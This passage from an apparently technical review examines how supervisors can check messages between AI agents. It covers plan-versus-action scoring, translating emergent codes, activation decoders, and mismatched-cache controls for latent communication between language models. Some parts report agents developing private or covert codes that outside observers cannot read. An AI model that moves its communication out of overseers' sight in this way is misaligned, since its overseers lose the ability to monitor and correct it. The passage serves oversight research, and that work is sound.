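Without plans, the figure was 13.39, so plans of every length helped. When agents shared only end points, the shortest plans worked best. When they shared all positions, medium-length plans worked best, even though Yang and colleagues found them less stable over time than short ones. The researchers suggest that the receiving network learned which parts of a plan to rely on. The difference between six and nine positions is small compared with the variation between trials (standard deviations of 0.48 and 0.78), but the same ordering appeared when agents could travel farther.

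A conventional planner could not discount unreliable plans in this way. On a map one unit wide, the remaining uncertainty was 16.90 with path lengths of 0.3 to 0.4 and 151.59 with lengths of 0.9 to 1.0. Agents followed only the first 0.2 of a path before replanning, so most of a long shared path was soon out of date. Yang and colleagues attribute the higher uncertainty to the confusion this caused. But longer paths also changed how each agent planned for itself, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

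These results make it risky to infer a plan's accuracy from its usefulness. A team can do better with plans that change more often, as long as the receivers have learned how far to trust them, but an outside observer hasn't had that training.

Sending a distribution helps an observer because it shows how unsure the sender is. A single imagined path, like the ones Hill and colleagues' agents use, looks equally definite whether the agent is certain or undecided. But one Gaussian can't represent two separate options. If four of the sampled routes go far to the left and four go far to the right, the mean is in the middle, where the agent doesn't plan to go.

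The driving system *IntNet* shares plans in a form that is easier to read. Each vehicle predicts its next observations and sends the probabilities its policy would then give to five actions: speed up, slow down, keep the same speed, change lane to the left, or change lane to the right. Its predictor learns from the observations that actually follow. The second-step forecast also uses the other vehicles' forecasts, whereas Kim and colleagues' agents hold the messages they received fixed.

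In simulation, all the communicating vehicles reached their destinations in 97.1% of highway episodes, 89.7% of intersection episodes and 93.2% of lane-merging episodes. The best rival method, which shared only features of the current state, had success rates of 77.6%, 75.4% and 66.1%. Communication mattered most in lane merging, where vehicles without it succeeded in only 10.3% of episodes.

The developers tested forecasts of one to six steps in the merging scenario and found that performance fell beyond two, so they used two throughout. They did not report results for a version that removed only the forecasts. IntNet also differs from its rivals in how it encodes, routes and combines messages, so the forecasts may account for only part of its lead. The developers never compared the forecasts with what the vehicles then did, although the format makes this unusually easy.

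### Scoring plans against what happened

In *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, a survey of about 400 publications, Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out that higher reward alone does not show that agents agree about their intentions. They found no auditable safety case linking what vehicles shared and negotiated to their planners' output and the outcome on the road. Wang and colleagues noted in 2022 that researchers had not extensively studied errors in the agents' learned models.

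The missing test is to compare each plan an agent sends with the path it then takes, separately for each number of steps ahead. The log loss used to score probes can also score plans, using the probability the plan gives each action. A tester could compute it directly from IntNet's messages. For Yang and colleagues' agents, the equivalent would use the probability density at the position the agent reached. Hill and colleagues' agents would have to imagine their path many times from the same state so that the tester could count how often each action came up. That would score the plan before compression, and the tester would still need a probe to find out how much of the plan an observer could recover from the eight symbols.

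As with probes, every score needs to be compared with the score of a simple forecast, such as "the agent will keep heading for the nearest goal it can see".

The tester should also separate what happens before teammates respond from what happens after. In Kim and colleagues' system, as on Hill and colleagues' grid, messages take one step to arrive, so nothing the teammates send at time t can affect the sender's action at time t. The action at t + 1 can depend on messages that teammates sent before receiving the sender's, as at the crossroads. The action at t + 2 is the first that can depend on a teammate's reply.

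In a simulator, a tester can save the state at time t and run the same episode forward in three ways:

1. Keep giving the sender the messages it had when it made its plan, and give its teammates an older message in place of the new plan. Departures from the plan then come from errors in the sender's model or from random draws.
2. Let new messages reach the sender, but still withhold its plan from its teammates. Any further departures come from news that teammates would have sent anyway.
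3. Deliver everything normally. Any further departures come from the teammates' responses to the plan.

Suppose the third action in the plan matches the real one 90% of the time in the first run, 85% in the second and 50% in the third. The agent predicts its own actions well, but its message is more like an opening offer than a commitment, so a supervisor should wait for the replies before relying on it. If the figure is 50% in all three runs, the agent predicted its actions poorly from the start, and waiting won't help.

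An agent may have a good reason to depart from its plan, such as a teammate having taken the goal, so the tester still has to check each departure before treating a low score in the third run as a fault.

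## Translating and interpreting learned messages

Unlike messages that carry a plan, messages in a learned code come with no description of their contents. A probe can show that these messages predict an action, but it covers only the targets it was trained to predict, and it doesn't explain what the messages mean. Several groups have therefore tried to translate learned messages into words.

### Why learned codes are hard to read

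Learned symbols are arbitrary, several can share a meaning, and a symbol that means "the nearer goal" can refer to different goals in different layouts. A reader with enough examples could work all of this out. Translation is much harder if the agents categorize the world by features that people don't notice.

*How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) describes a game in which a sender and a receiver see the same two photographs, each of a different kind of thing. The sender knows which one is the target and sends one of 100 symbols, and the receiver has to pick the target. In a second version, the receiver sees different photographs of the same two kinds of thing, such as another beaver, which should push the agents to communicate about beavers in general.

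The researchers compared how similar pairs of images were inside each agent's network. In successful runs of the first version, the two agents' similarities correlated at 0.98. But each agent's similarities correlated at only 0.33 with those in the input, which came from an image-recognition network that distinguishes kinds of object well. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the sender. An image of a cabin in a field and an image of a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the input and 0.94 in the sender.

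The agents then played with pairs of pseudo-images made of random noise, which contain no objects at all. Agents trained on the first version picked the target 95% of the time and agents trained on the second 87%, where guessing would give 50%. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) offers an explanation: agents can win such games with something like a hash, an arbitrary code computed from low-level details of the image. (As *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out, models like these usually take their image features from a fixed, pre-trained network. The result therefore concerns how symbols relate to those features, not how agents would learn to see.)

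The symbols also depended on the context. When the researchers swapped which of two noise images was the target, the sender's most likely symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs. Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the sender compares the two images instead of naming a property of one. The 99% figure alone doesn't establish this, because 100 equally common symbols with fixed meanings would also differ in 99% of random pairs. They also report the same patterns with only two symbols, which is better evidence. With two fixed meanings, both images would get the same symbol at least half the time, so success could not exceed 75%. A dictionary for a code like this would need entries such as "whichever of these two images has more of some unnamed property", and a reader who couldn't see the pair would learn almost nothing from the symbol.

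### Codes that only one partner understands

A code can also be specific to one pair of agents, or even to one direction of their conversation. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a foraging game in which two agents move on a five-by-five grid that holds two items. Each agent sees only the cells around it and the score of only one item, and neither can see the other. They succeed only if they pick up the higher-scoring item at the same moment. At each step, each agent sends one of four symbols.

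| Training | Success with a partner | Success with a copy of itself | Similarity of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, always with each other | 98.7% | 6.5% | 0.215 |
| Two agents, sometimes with a copy | 96.8% | 96.8% | 0.598 |
| Three agents, in changing pairs | 97.7% | 94.4% | 0.527 |

The last column shows how often two agents send the same symbol in the same situation. Agents choosing evenly and at random among four symbols would score 0.25, so the first pair had no vocabulary in common. Each agent sent messages in one code and understood another. An agent that never receives its own messages has no reason to learn to understand them, but training with a copy of itself or with a third agent gives it one.

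Translating the first pair's exchanges would require a separate dictionary for each agent, because one built from a single agent's messages would give wrong translations of the other's replies. Language models can also develop private codes. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers told agents to invent a covert language, agents with similar architectures could partly infer each other's codes, while outside observers could not understand them.

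### Matching beliefs

Translators of human languages usually learn from texts that exist in both languages. No such texts exist for a code that two networks made up. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, got around this by treating a message and a phrase as equivalent if they would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. The method has four steps:

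1. From recordings of the agents, estimate p(m | x), the probability that a speaker in situation x sends message m.
2. From recordings of people playing the same game, estimate p(w | x), the probability that a person in situation x says phrase w.
3. Use Bayes' rule to work out what a listener who sees y should believe after each message:

β(m, y) = p(x | m, y) = p(m | x) p(x, y) / Σₓ′ p(m | x′) p(x′, y).

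4. Do the same for each phrase, and choose the phrase with the lowest score

q(m, w) = E[ D( β(m, y) ‖ β(w, y) ) ].

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, and the average runs over situations in which both the message and the phrase are likely. A score of zero means the two always lead to identical beliefs. There are too many situations to sum over, so the researchers sampled them.

Belief matching can translate a message into a less common phrase that conveys the same thing. A simpler method would choose the phrase people most often say in the situations where the message occurs. If drivers mostly say "ok" at a junction, that method would translate a car's message there as "ok", however much the message conveyed.

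Matching beliefs can also conflict with what helps the team. Andreas and colleagues imagine one language with a name for each of three shapes and another with only two words, "few" and "many", for the number of sides. "Many" covers the hexagon and one other shape. The listener has to pull a lever according to the target's size. Belief matching translates "hexagon" as "many", which leaves the listener undecided between two shapes (a divergence of 1 bit), while "few" would rule out the hexagon (an infinite divergence). But the hexagon and the one shape with few sides are both large, so only "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the right lever. A translator trained only on the team's success would therefore choose "few" and give an observer a false belief.

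Andreas and colleagues chose accurate beliefs and proved that this choice reduces reward by a limited amount. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the listener acts optimally on its beliefs and q is at most D nats, translation lowers the expected reward by at most √(2D). A score of 0.02 nats therefore guarantees a loss of no more than 0.2. Above 0.5 nats, the bound is greater than 1, the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. This is the case for "many" as a translation of "hexagon", which scores 0.69 nats.

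They tested the method on naming colours, telling birds apart and a driving game in which two cars that can't see each other have to cross a junction. A listener received a translated message and two possible situations, and had to say which one the speaker had been in. A model fitted to human data stood in for human listeners, and its answers matched real people's 77% of the time in the driving game. The table shows how often listeners were right in that game.

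| Translation | From agent to model human | From human to agent |
|---|---|---|
| Belief matching | 57% | 61% |
| Random phrase or message | 50% | 50% |
| Most frequent match | 45% | 45% |

Without translation, the model human identified a human speaker's situation 77% of the time, and an agent identified another agent's 85% of the time. The first column is the one that matters to a supervisor, and 57% is only slightly better than a coin toss. Belief matching did much better on colours, where the model human scored slightly higher with translated messages than with people's own descriptions. A colour message describes a single thing, whereas a driving message may concern position, speed, the route or what the other car has just sent.

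In another test, an agent drove alongside a replay of a real person's game and received translations of that person's messages. It completed 67% of games with belief matching and 64% with random translations, so completion depended little on the translation.

Even a perfect version of this method would translate what a message implies about the speaker's situation, not its plans. Andreas and colleagues also simplified the first step by estimating how messages depend on the agent's current observation, without its memory. The effect of a decision the agent made two steps earlier and kept in memory would therefore be averaged out before the translation began. One remedy would be to replace x with the speaker's later route or final goal, and look for the phrase that leads a listener to expect the same route. That would require recordings in which people talk about where they are going.

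### Translation from unpaired texts

Belief matching can only choose from phrases that people used in the same game. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) translated agents' messages into whole English sentences without any examples of messages paired with translations. Their sender describes a photograph in six symbols from a set of 64, and the receiver picks it out of ten candidates. The researchers treated the messages as texts in an unknown language and trained a translation system on them and on a separate collection of English image captions. Part of the training is back-translation, in which the system translates a text into the other language and learns to recover the original from that translation.

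To score the results, they compared each translation with five human-written captions of the photograph and kept the best match. Scores on BLEU, a standard measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 100, ranged from 6.08 to 9.21 depending on the version of the game. The same approach scored 5.65 on Chinese captions, with less data, and 0.07 on messages from untrained agents.

The untrained agents are a weak baseline. A system that ignored the messages and wrote the same typical caption every time would probably score well above 0.07, because captions resemble each other. Scoring each translation against the captions of a different photograph would show how much of the match comes from the message. A second measure, which compares text directly with the image, gave 0.19 for the best translations, 0.15 for the untrained agents and 0.29 for real captions. The best translations' gain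 over the untrained agents was therefore less than a third of the gain for real captions.

The translations usually captured the picture's main subject and sometimes added to it. One ended with "and a mouse", although the picture had no mouse. Levy and colleagues suspect that the system had learned how long a caption normally is and added words to reach that length. They also found that translation scores from different training runs were uncorrelated, even for the same test images and the same type of game, which suggests that each run had produced its own code.

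### Testing a guess about the content

A less ambitious approach is to guess what the messages are about and check the guess. Wolff and colleagues did this for their two games, first using saliency maps to see when during training the messages began to matter. The saliency of input i is |∂F/∂xᵢ|, the rate at which the network's output F changes as that input changes. The share of steps with a highly salient message input rose along with the agents' scores, though less clearly for longer messages. Saliency takes little enough computation to track throughout training, but it is noisy, and Wolff and colleagues recommend it only for exploration. It is also poorly suited to symbols, since the agent could never receive a slightly altered symbol.

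The hypothesis for Pong was that the agents were telling each other which of them was higher up. A classifier given only the messages identified the higher agent in 68% to 72% of cases, depending on message length. A classifier given an agent's whole observation, including the message it had received, was right in 88% to 93% of cases. In Collectors, accuracy in predicting the agents' targets rose from 79% with messages alone to 96% with the whole observation.

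The gap between the two classifiers could mean that the symbols' meanings depend on the scene. It could also mean that the answer can be predicted from the scene alone, without any message. Wolff and colleagues think the second explanation is less likely, because they trained the classifiers on steps where changing the message would have changed the receiver's behaviour. A probe trained only on the observations would have shown which explanation was right.

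### Orderly codes

Researchers often look for structure in a code before trying to read it, usually by measuring topographic similarity. For every pair of situations, they measure the distance between the situations and the distance between their messages, then compute the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. A high score means that similar situations get similar messages.

Suppose a sender plans which of two goals to take and whether to go by the left or the right. Here are two codes for the four plans.

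| Plan | Orderly code | Scrambled code |
|---|---|---|
| Upper goal, by the left | 00 | 00 |
| Upper goal, by the right | 01 | 11 |
| Lower goal, by the left | 10 | 10 |
| Lower goal, by the right | 11 | 01 |

If distance is the number of parts or symbols that differ, the orderly code has a topographic similarity of 1 and the scrambled code has −0.5. Yet in both codes each message identifies the plan exactly, so both carry 2 bits when the plans are equally likely. The orderly code is easier to learn, and someone who has seen three of its messages could guess the fourth.

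The score also depends on what the tester measures distances between. A sender that reports its own row and column in two symbols can score 1 for position while revealing nothing about which goal it has chosen. In the foraging game, Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues used the positions and scores of the items, so their figures show how systematically the agents described the items, not how well they disclosed their next moves. The highest figure came from a population of two agents that had also trained with copies of themselves. The researchers warn against reading much into it, because a code fitted to one partner may not work with others.

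Codes seem easier to translate when similar inputs get similar messages. Levy and colleagues found that codes with more of this property, called topographic similarity, tended to score better on one of their translation measures, though the translations described pictures rather than the agents' intentions.

### Turning hidden states into text

*Beyond tokens* describes a common compromise in systems built on language models, in which agents send each other latent messages but use text wherever people need to check the work. Supervisors who also want to check the latent messages need a way to turn a model's internal numbers into text.

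*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the most developed method so far. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy receives an internal vector h and writes a short description of it. The other produces an approximation of the vector, ĥ, from the description alone. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖². For three of Anthropic's Claude models, the rebuilt vectors captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

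One of their examples concerns planning by Claude Opus 4.6, which had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description at the end of that line, before the model had written any of the second, mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, rebuilt a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's internal state. When the added difference was strong enough, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The description had therefore picked up something that influenced a later choice.

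The descriptions also contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims were more often true when they were about the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

All of this work concerns states inside one model. *LatentLens* (2026) notes that work on recovering text from latent reasoning has likewise studied reasoning within a model, while it studies the channel between agents. An existing describer could be used on a latent message taken from the layer it was trained on, but a message taken from another layer, or a key-value cache, would probably need a new describer. *HyLaT* (2026) also examined messages between agents and found that they cluster by subject area, which reveals much less than a readable sentence would.

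Developers can also train the sender to make its vectors decodable. *LatentRAG* (2026) describes a search agent that works with latent thoughts and queries and learns to reconstruct both as text. A decoded query is close to a statement of intention because it describes what the agent is about to look up. A tester could compare it with the documents the agent then retrieves.

Decoding may fail when a model's answer is wrong, which is when a supervisor most needs it. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) reports that simple methods could recover the expected reasoning steps from a model's latent states when its answer was correct, but less readily when it was wrong.

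Some decoders answer questions instead of writing descriptions. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models, called oracles, to answer questions about another model's internal vectors, so a supervisor could ask which goal the sender has chosen. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested when to trust the answers, using models that had learned a secret word. For free-text answers, the best guide to whether to trust the oracle was how often it gave the same answer in twenty attempts.

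### When the translator adds meaning

The main objection to all these methods is that a system trained to write fluent English will do so whether or not the message supports it. The extra mouse is a harmless example. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) describes a decoder for latent reasoning that kept the logic of a calculation but wrote "Ethan" for "Eliza" and "miles" for "meters". Its developers call these slips inconsequential, which is reasonable when the calculation is still correct, but a wrong name would change the meaning of a message about which teammate will take which goal.

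A translator may also supply content from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found signs that such translators draw on what they learned in training rather than on the vectors they are supposed to describe. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) likewise attributes some explanations to the translator's own processing.

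A translation can be wrong even if it can be turned back into the original message. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify a vector and still be wrong about what the vector does. On the grid, a translator could write "lower goal" for every message about the upper goal, and "upper goal" for every message about the lower one. Translating back would recover every message perfectly, but an observer who believed the text would be wrong every time. Levy and colleagues propose translating messages into English and back, then having the receiver judge the result, but this translator would pass that test too.

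A translator that swaps "upper" and "lower" would fail at once if the tester scored its text by how well a reader could predict the agents' actions from it, and this is the best reply to the objection. The reader has to take the words in their ordinary sense. A probe trained on the translations would learn that "lower" precedes moves to the upper goal, so the swapped translator would get a perfect score.

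A translator that sees the scene as well as the message needs the same check with shuffled messages as a probe does. If a reader names the sender's goal correctly 80% of the time with the right messages and 78% with messages from other episodes, the translator is mostly guessing from the scene. A translator that sees only the message can't add information about the action, because

I(T; A) ≤ I(M; A),

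where T is the translated text. It can still make the text sound more certain than the message warrants, so the tester should ask the reader for probabilities and score them by log loss.

Editing the text, as in the rhyme experiment, goes further than prediction by testing whether the state behind the text affects behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show a causal connection, but point out that the altered vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may be responding as it would to a new instruction. Delivering an edited message to a teammate also doesn't test the sender's plan, because the resulting change is in the teammate's behaviour.

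Scoring by actions also tests only the parts of a translation that affect the prediction. Suppose a message is translated as "I'm going to the upper goal because the lower one is blocked". If the sender goes to the upper goal, the first half was right, but the stated reason could be made up. To test the reason, the tester would have to unblock the lower goal and see whether the sender changes course.

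## Replacing hidden-state messages between language models

A tester can check whether a latent message matters, without translating it, by giving the receiver a different message and seeing what changes. Three research groups did this in 2026 with language models that exchange internal states. They found that such messages can carry facts from one model to another almost perfectly. But on several standard benchmarks, the receiver did about as well with a message about a different question as with the original message.

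### How the messages travel

A language model uses the hidden state of its last layer to choose each token. Its key-value cache is much larger than that hidden state because it holds two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token in every layer.

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Interlat, a system that sends hidden states from one language model to another. The first model writes a plan for a task in ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household chores, and Interlat keeps the hidden state from which the model chose each token. A small trained network adjusts these states, and Interlat inserts them into the input of the second model, the actor, which issues commands such as "open" and "take". In this version, a supervisor could read the plan because it also exists as text. In a compressed version, the first model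 produces as few as eight vectors without writing the plan as text.

LatentMAS, which Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, sends caches. In one arrangement, copies of the same model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver:

1. The planner reads the question and the instructions for its role.
2. Instead of writing, it takes its last hidden state, h, and converts it into an input, e = hW, where the matrix W makes h resemble an ordinary token. It processes e, gets a new hidden state and repeats, often for 40 to 80 steps. Zou and colleagues call these states "latent thoughts".
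3. LatentMAS copies the planner's whole cache, which covers both the text it read and its latent thoughts, and places it in front of the critic's own cache in every layer.
4. The critic and the refiner repeat the process, and the solver writes the answer as text.

(The agents in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) work in much the same way.)

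C2C, short for *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), connects two different models. Both read the same input X, and a trained network F combines their caches:

new cache at layer n = Cₙ(X) + Fₙ( Cₙ(X), Sₙ(X) ),

where C is the receiver's cache and S is the matching layer of the sender's. The receiver keeps its own cache and F only adds to it. This seems to matter, since *Close Enough is Nowhere Near* (2026) reports that a model fails when another model's cache replaces its own, but can use the other cache as an addition.

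### Why a higher score is not enough

In the arrangement described above, LatentMAS scored 2.8% higher on average than similar agents that exchanged text, and it ran about four times as fast. Zou and colleagues call the transfer lossless because they prove that a receiver given the sender's cache produces the same output as if it had processed the sender's outputs directly.

Even when a transfer is lossless, the receiver may not have needed what arrived, and its answer may not have depended on it. Every agent in the chain gets the question, so the solver could often answer it without the message. An extra cache might also help for reasons unrelated to its content, such as by making the model more likely to answer in the expected format.

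To separate these explanations, a tester can compare the real message with several substitutes.

| What the receiver gets instead | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Whether the channel helps overall |
| A message about a different example | Whether content about this example helps |
| Zeros, in a message of the same size | What the receiver loses when the channel stays but its contents go |
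| Random noise with similar statistics | Whether the receiver reacts to the channel at all |
| A message it generated itself, with equal computation | Whether a second agent adds anything |

The mismatched message is the most useful of these for studying content. If a tester shuffles the messages within a batch, the receiver still gets exactly the same collection of messages, only with the wrong questions. The overall effect of the channel also splits into two parts:

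U(real) − U(none) = [ U(mismatched) − U(none) ] + [ U(real) − U(mismatched) ],

where U is accuracy. The first bracket is the effect of getting any message, and the second is the effect of getting the right one.

### Early controls in a household simulation

Du and colleagues ran several of these controls. The table shows how often the actor completed its task when they used a model with 7 billion parameters.

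| What the actor got | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Real hidden states | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| The same plan as text | 64.3% | 62.4% |
| Hidden states from a different task | 61.4% | 61.9% |
| Nothing | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| Noise with the same mean and covariance | 65.7% | 64.9% |
| Noise with the same covariance and a mean of zero | 60.0% | 61.9% |

On familiar tasks, the real message added about 8 points and a mismatched one added nothing, so the actor seems to have used the content. However, training had rewarded the actor for responding differently to matched and mismatched messages, which accounts for some of this sensitivity. A model trained without any plans completed 65.7% of familiar tasks, about 5 points less than the team with messages.

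On new tasks, noise with the same mean and covariance as the real message did almost as well as the message itself. This could mean that the order and detail of the hidden states hardly mattered on those tasks. But noise that copies the statistics of each individual message is not free of content, because a message's mean can carry information about the task. The benefit disappeared when the noise had a mean of zero.

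### Effects that cancel out

Zhang and Emu applied the mismatched-message test to LatentMAS, using two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used school maths problems (GSM8K), science questions (ARC-Challenge) and competition maths (MATH-500). For each problem, they tried four mismatched messages of about the right length and averaged the results. All effects in the table are in percentage points.

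| Benchmark and model | Overall effect | Any message | Right content | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 | 100 |
| GSM8K, 8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 | 60 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 | 80 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 | 40 |
| MATH-500, 4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 | 60 |
| MATH-500, 8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 | 40 |

In the first row, a message about a different problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and the right content recovered 5.17 of them. The receiver was using the content, but the harm from receiving any cache slightly outweighed the benefit, so the total alone would make the channel look useless. On MATH-500 with the larger model, by contrast, a gain of 10 points came mostly from having any message, whatever its content.

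The samples are small. Zhang and Emu ran the GSM8K problems three times with the smaller model and twice with the larger one, and the MATH-500 problems only once. With 40 problems, a gain of 10 percentage points is four more correct answers. The statistical intervals for both parts of the first row exclude zero, but several of the other effects could easily be due to chance.

A message's content can also matter even when it doesn't need to come from a second agent. On GSM8K with the smaller model, accuracy was 2 points lower with the real message than with one the receiver had generated for itself, although the interval for this difference includes zero. Zhang and Emu also measured how far a message shifted the receiver's probabilities for its first token, a version of the listening measures used with trained agents. Large shifts often brought no gain in accuracy, and accuracy on MATH-500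 rose even in runs where the shift was small.

### When the receiver needs the facts

A receiver that can solve a problem alone has little need for a message, so a small content effect could mean either that the channel works badly or that the message was redundant. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) separated these possibilities in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by using a task that the receiver could not do alone.

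The sender in LatentMAS saw four lines of the form "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", with names and words made of random letters. The receiver saw only one of the signal words and had to choose which of the four names went with it. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B over three runs of 500 questions.

| Cache the receiver got | Correct answers |
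|---|---|
| From the sender with the right lines | 100% |
| From a sender that saw lines unrelated to the question | 23–25% |
| From a different example | 11–12% |
| Zeros | About 2% |

The channel clearly delivered the facts. Mismatched caches pushed accuracy below chance because the receiver used the wrong facts they contained. In about 64% of cases, it gave the answer that would have been correct for the example the cache came from, compared with 21–23% when the cache held unrelated lines.

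Three other models got at least 99% right with the correct cache, and Mistral-Nemo-12B got about 85%. The result also held when the facts appeared in short paragraphs instead of a list. When Cheng and colleagues put the right lines in the receiver's own prompt as well, it scored 100% even with a mismatched cache. The same kind of cache therefore changed accuracy only when the receiver lacked the facts. (A score of 100% leaves no room to detect any further benefit from the right cache.)

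### Showing that a difference is small

Cheng and colleagues then ran the test on ordinary benchmarks, where they expected little or no content effect. A standard significance test can't establish that the effect is small or absent, because it may find no difference when there is too little data.

Unlike a standard significance test, an equivalence test presumes a meaningful difference until the data rule it out. The tester chooses a margin in advance, say ±2.8 points, and tests two hypotheses: that the true difference is at or above +2.8, and that it is at or below −2.8. If the data reject both, the tester concludes that the difference lies within the margin. For a single comparison at the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval fits inside the margin.

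The MedQA results, on medical exam questions with Qwen3-8B, show how this works. In five runs, accuracy with the right cache minus accuracy with a mismatched cache was +1.2, −2.0, +2.4, −1.0 and +1.4 points. The mean is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 1.83. With five runs, the interval is

0.40 ± 2.13 × 1.83 / √5, or −1.34 to +2.14,

which fits inside ±2.8. (The factor 2.13 comes from the t distribution and allows for the small number of runs.)

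All seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark passed the equivalence test after correction for multiple tests. The right cache had a detectable advantage in only one of them, 1.52 points on GSM8K with the 4B model. Mistral-Nemo showed no advantage, but its results varied too much to establish equivalence. Zhang and Emu had set a stricter margin of ±1 point, and none of the intervals they plotted for the effects of content and of a second agent fit inside it. That is unsurprising given their sample sizes, because if two messages lead to different results on 10% of problems, getting a 90% interval inside ±1 point takes roughly 2,700 problems.

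Cheng and colleagues set their margin at the average gain that Zou and colleagues claimed for LatentMAS, so a pass would mean the content effect was smaller than the claimed gain. That margin seems generous, because the simple average gain is about 1.5 points across the 24 comparisons with text-based agents that Zou and colleagues tabulate for this arrangement and the Qwen3 models. With a margin of 1.5, four of the seven combinations would still pass.

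The intervals also cover only the random sampling in the receiver's answers, because each run used the same 500 questions with the same mismatched caches. Strictly, the bound applies only to those questions. Cheng and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test on 500 questions from the benchmark's official test set, and the right cache did 0.64 points worse than a mismatched one, so the finding doesn't seem to depend on the original choice of questions.

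### What a cache does besides inform

Cheng and colleagues also ran the receiver with no cache. Their accuracies allow the same split of effects that Zhang and Emu made.

| Benchmark and model | No cache | Zeros | Mismatched | Right cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | 92.4% | 92.0% | 89.2% | 90.8% |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | 95.6% | 95.8% | 88.1% | 88.3% |
| GSM8K, 8B | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
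| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 96.6% | 96.2% | 97.0% | 96.6% |
| MedQA, 8B | 64.2% | 60.5% | 74.8% | 75.2% |

On GSM8K with the smaller model, receiving any message lowered accuracy by 3.12 points and the right content raised it by 1.52, for an overall effect of −1.60 points. Zhang and Emu found larger effects in the same directions. At 8B, they also found that the right content lowered accuracy, but here the right and mismatched caches gave identical accuracy.

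The MedQA row shows how misleading zeros can be as a control. Replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with a cache about a different patient lowered it by only 0.4, so little of the drop came from losing information about the patient. Of the other 14.3 points, 3.7 were damage done by the zeros themselves, since the receiver did better with no cache than with a zeroed one. The remaining 10.6 came from losing the benefit of having any well-formed cache.

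Much of that 11-point rise on the medical exam may have come from better formatting rather than better medical reasoning. Without a cache, the scoring program could not read the format of 554 of the receiver's 2,500 answers, compared with 34 when the receiver had the right cache. Among the readable answers, the receiver was right about 82% of the time without a cache and 76% with one. This doesn't show that the cache made its medical reasoning worse, because the unreadable answers may have been to harder questions.

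Random noise is an even worse control for content. It cut the Qwen3 models' accuracy to almost zero on every benchmark, so a tester who compared the real cache only with noise would have credited the cache with an effect of more than 90 points on GSM8K. The collapse does confirm that what passes through the channel reaches the receiver's computation.

### Other channels and real documents

A channel can fail to deliver information even when the receiver needs it. Cheng and colleagues gave the random-letter task to C2C, with a Qwen2.5-7B sender and a Qwen3-8B receiver. The receiver answered correctly about 23% of the time, whether it received the right cache or a mismatched one. It scored almost 100% with the facts in its prompt, so it could do the task. However, C2C's designers built it for two models that read the same input, and in this test only the sender had the facts. Cheng and colleagues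 also tested only one pair of models.

A third system, KVComm, sends the cache from only some layers (11 of 36 in this test). It scored about 32% with the right cache and 23% with a mismatched one, so the cache conveyed some of the facts.

These tests used artificial facts. Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack*, used real Wikipedia articles, divided among three senders. A fourth agent, the receiver, had to combine their evidence to answer questions such as what the highest elevation is in each of the five largest US states. In their system, CacheBack, each sender passes on parts of its internal state chosen according to the receiver's question.

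When the researchers made the senders select material for an unrelated question, the share of the needed evidence that reached the receiver fell from 91% to 65%, and accuracy fell from 46% to 23%. The messages still came from the right articles, so this isn't quite a mismatched-message test. But it shows that content can matter a great deal on natural text when the receiver hasn't read the source.

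CacheBack also shows how much of a latent message may just be copied input. Each selected piece corresponds either to a token of the original article or to a latent thought. Rossi and colleagues can send the article tokens as ordinary token numbers, which a supervisor could turn back into words, but the latent thoughts have no corresponding text.

In LatentMAS too, the receiver may get the facts from the copied input. When Cheng and colleagues used a setting that keeps only the newest latent thoughts and discards the rest of the cache, accuracy on the random-letter task fell to about 3.5% with both right and mismatched caches. Most of the answers were also unreadable, so the setting may have disrupted the receiver in other ways. Still, these results don't show that the latent thoughts carried the facts, let alone a plan.

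### Changing a fact to steer the answer

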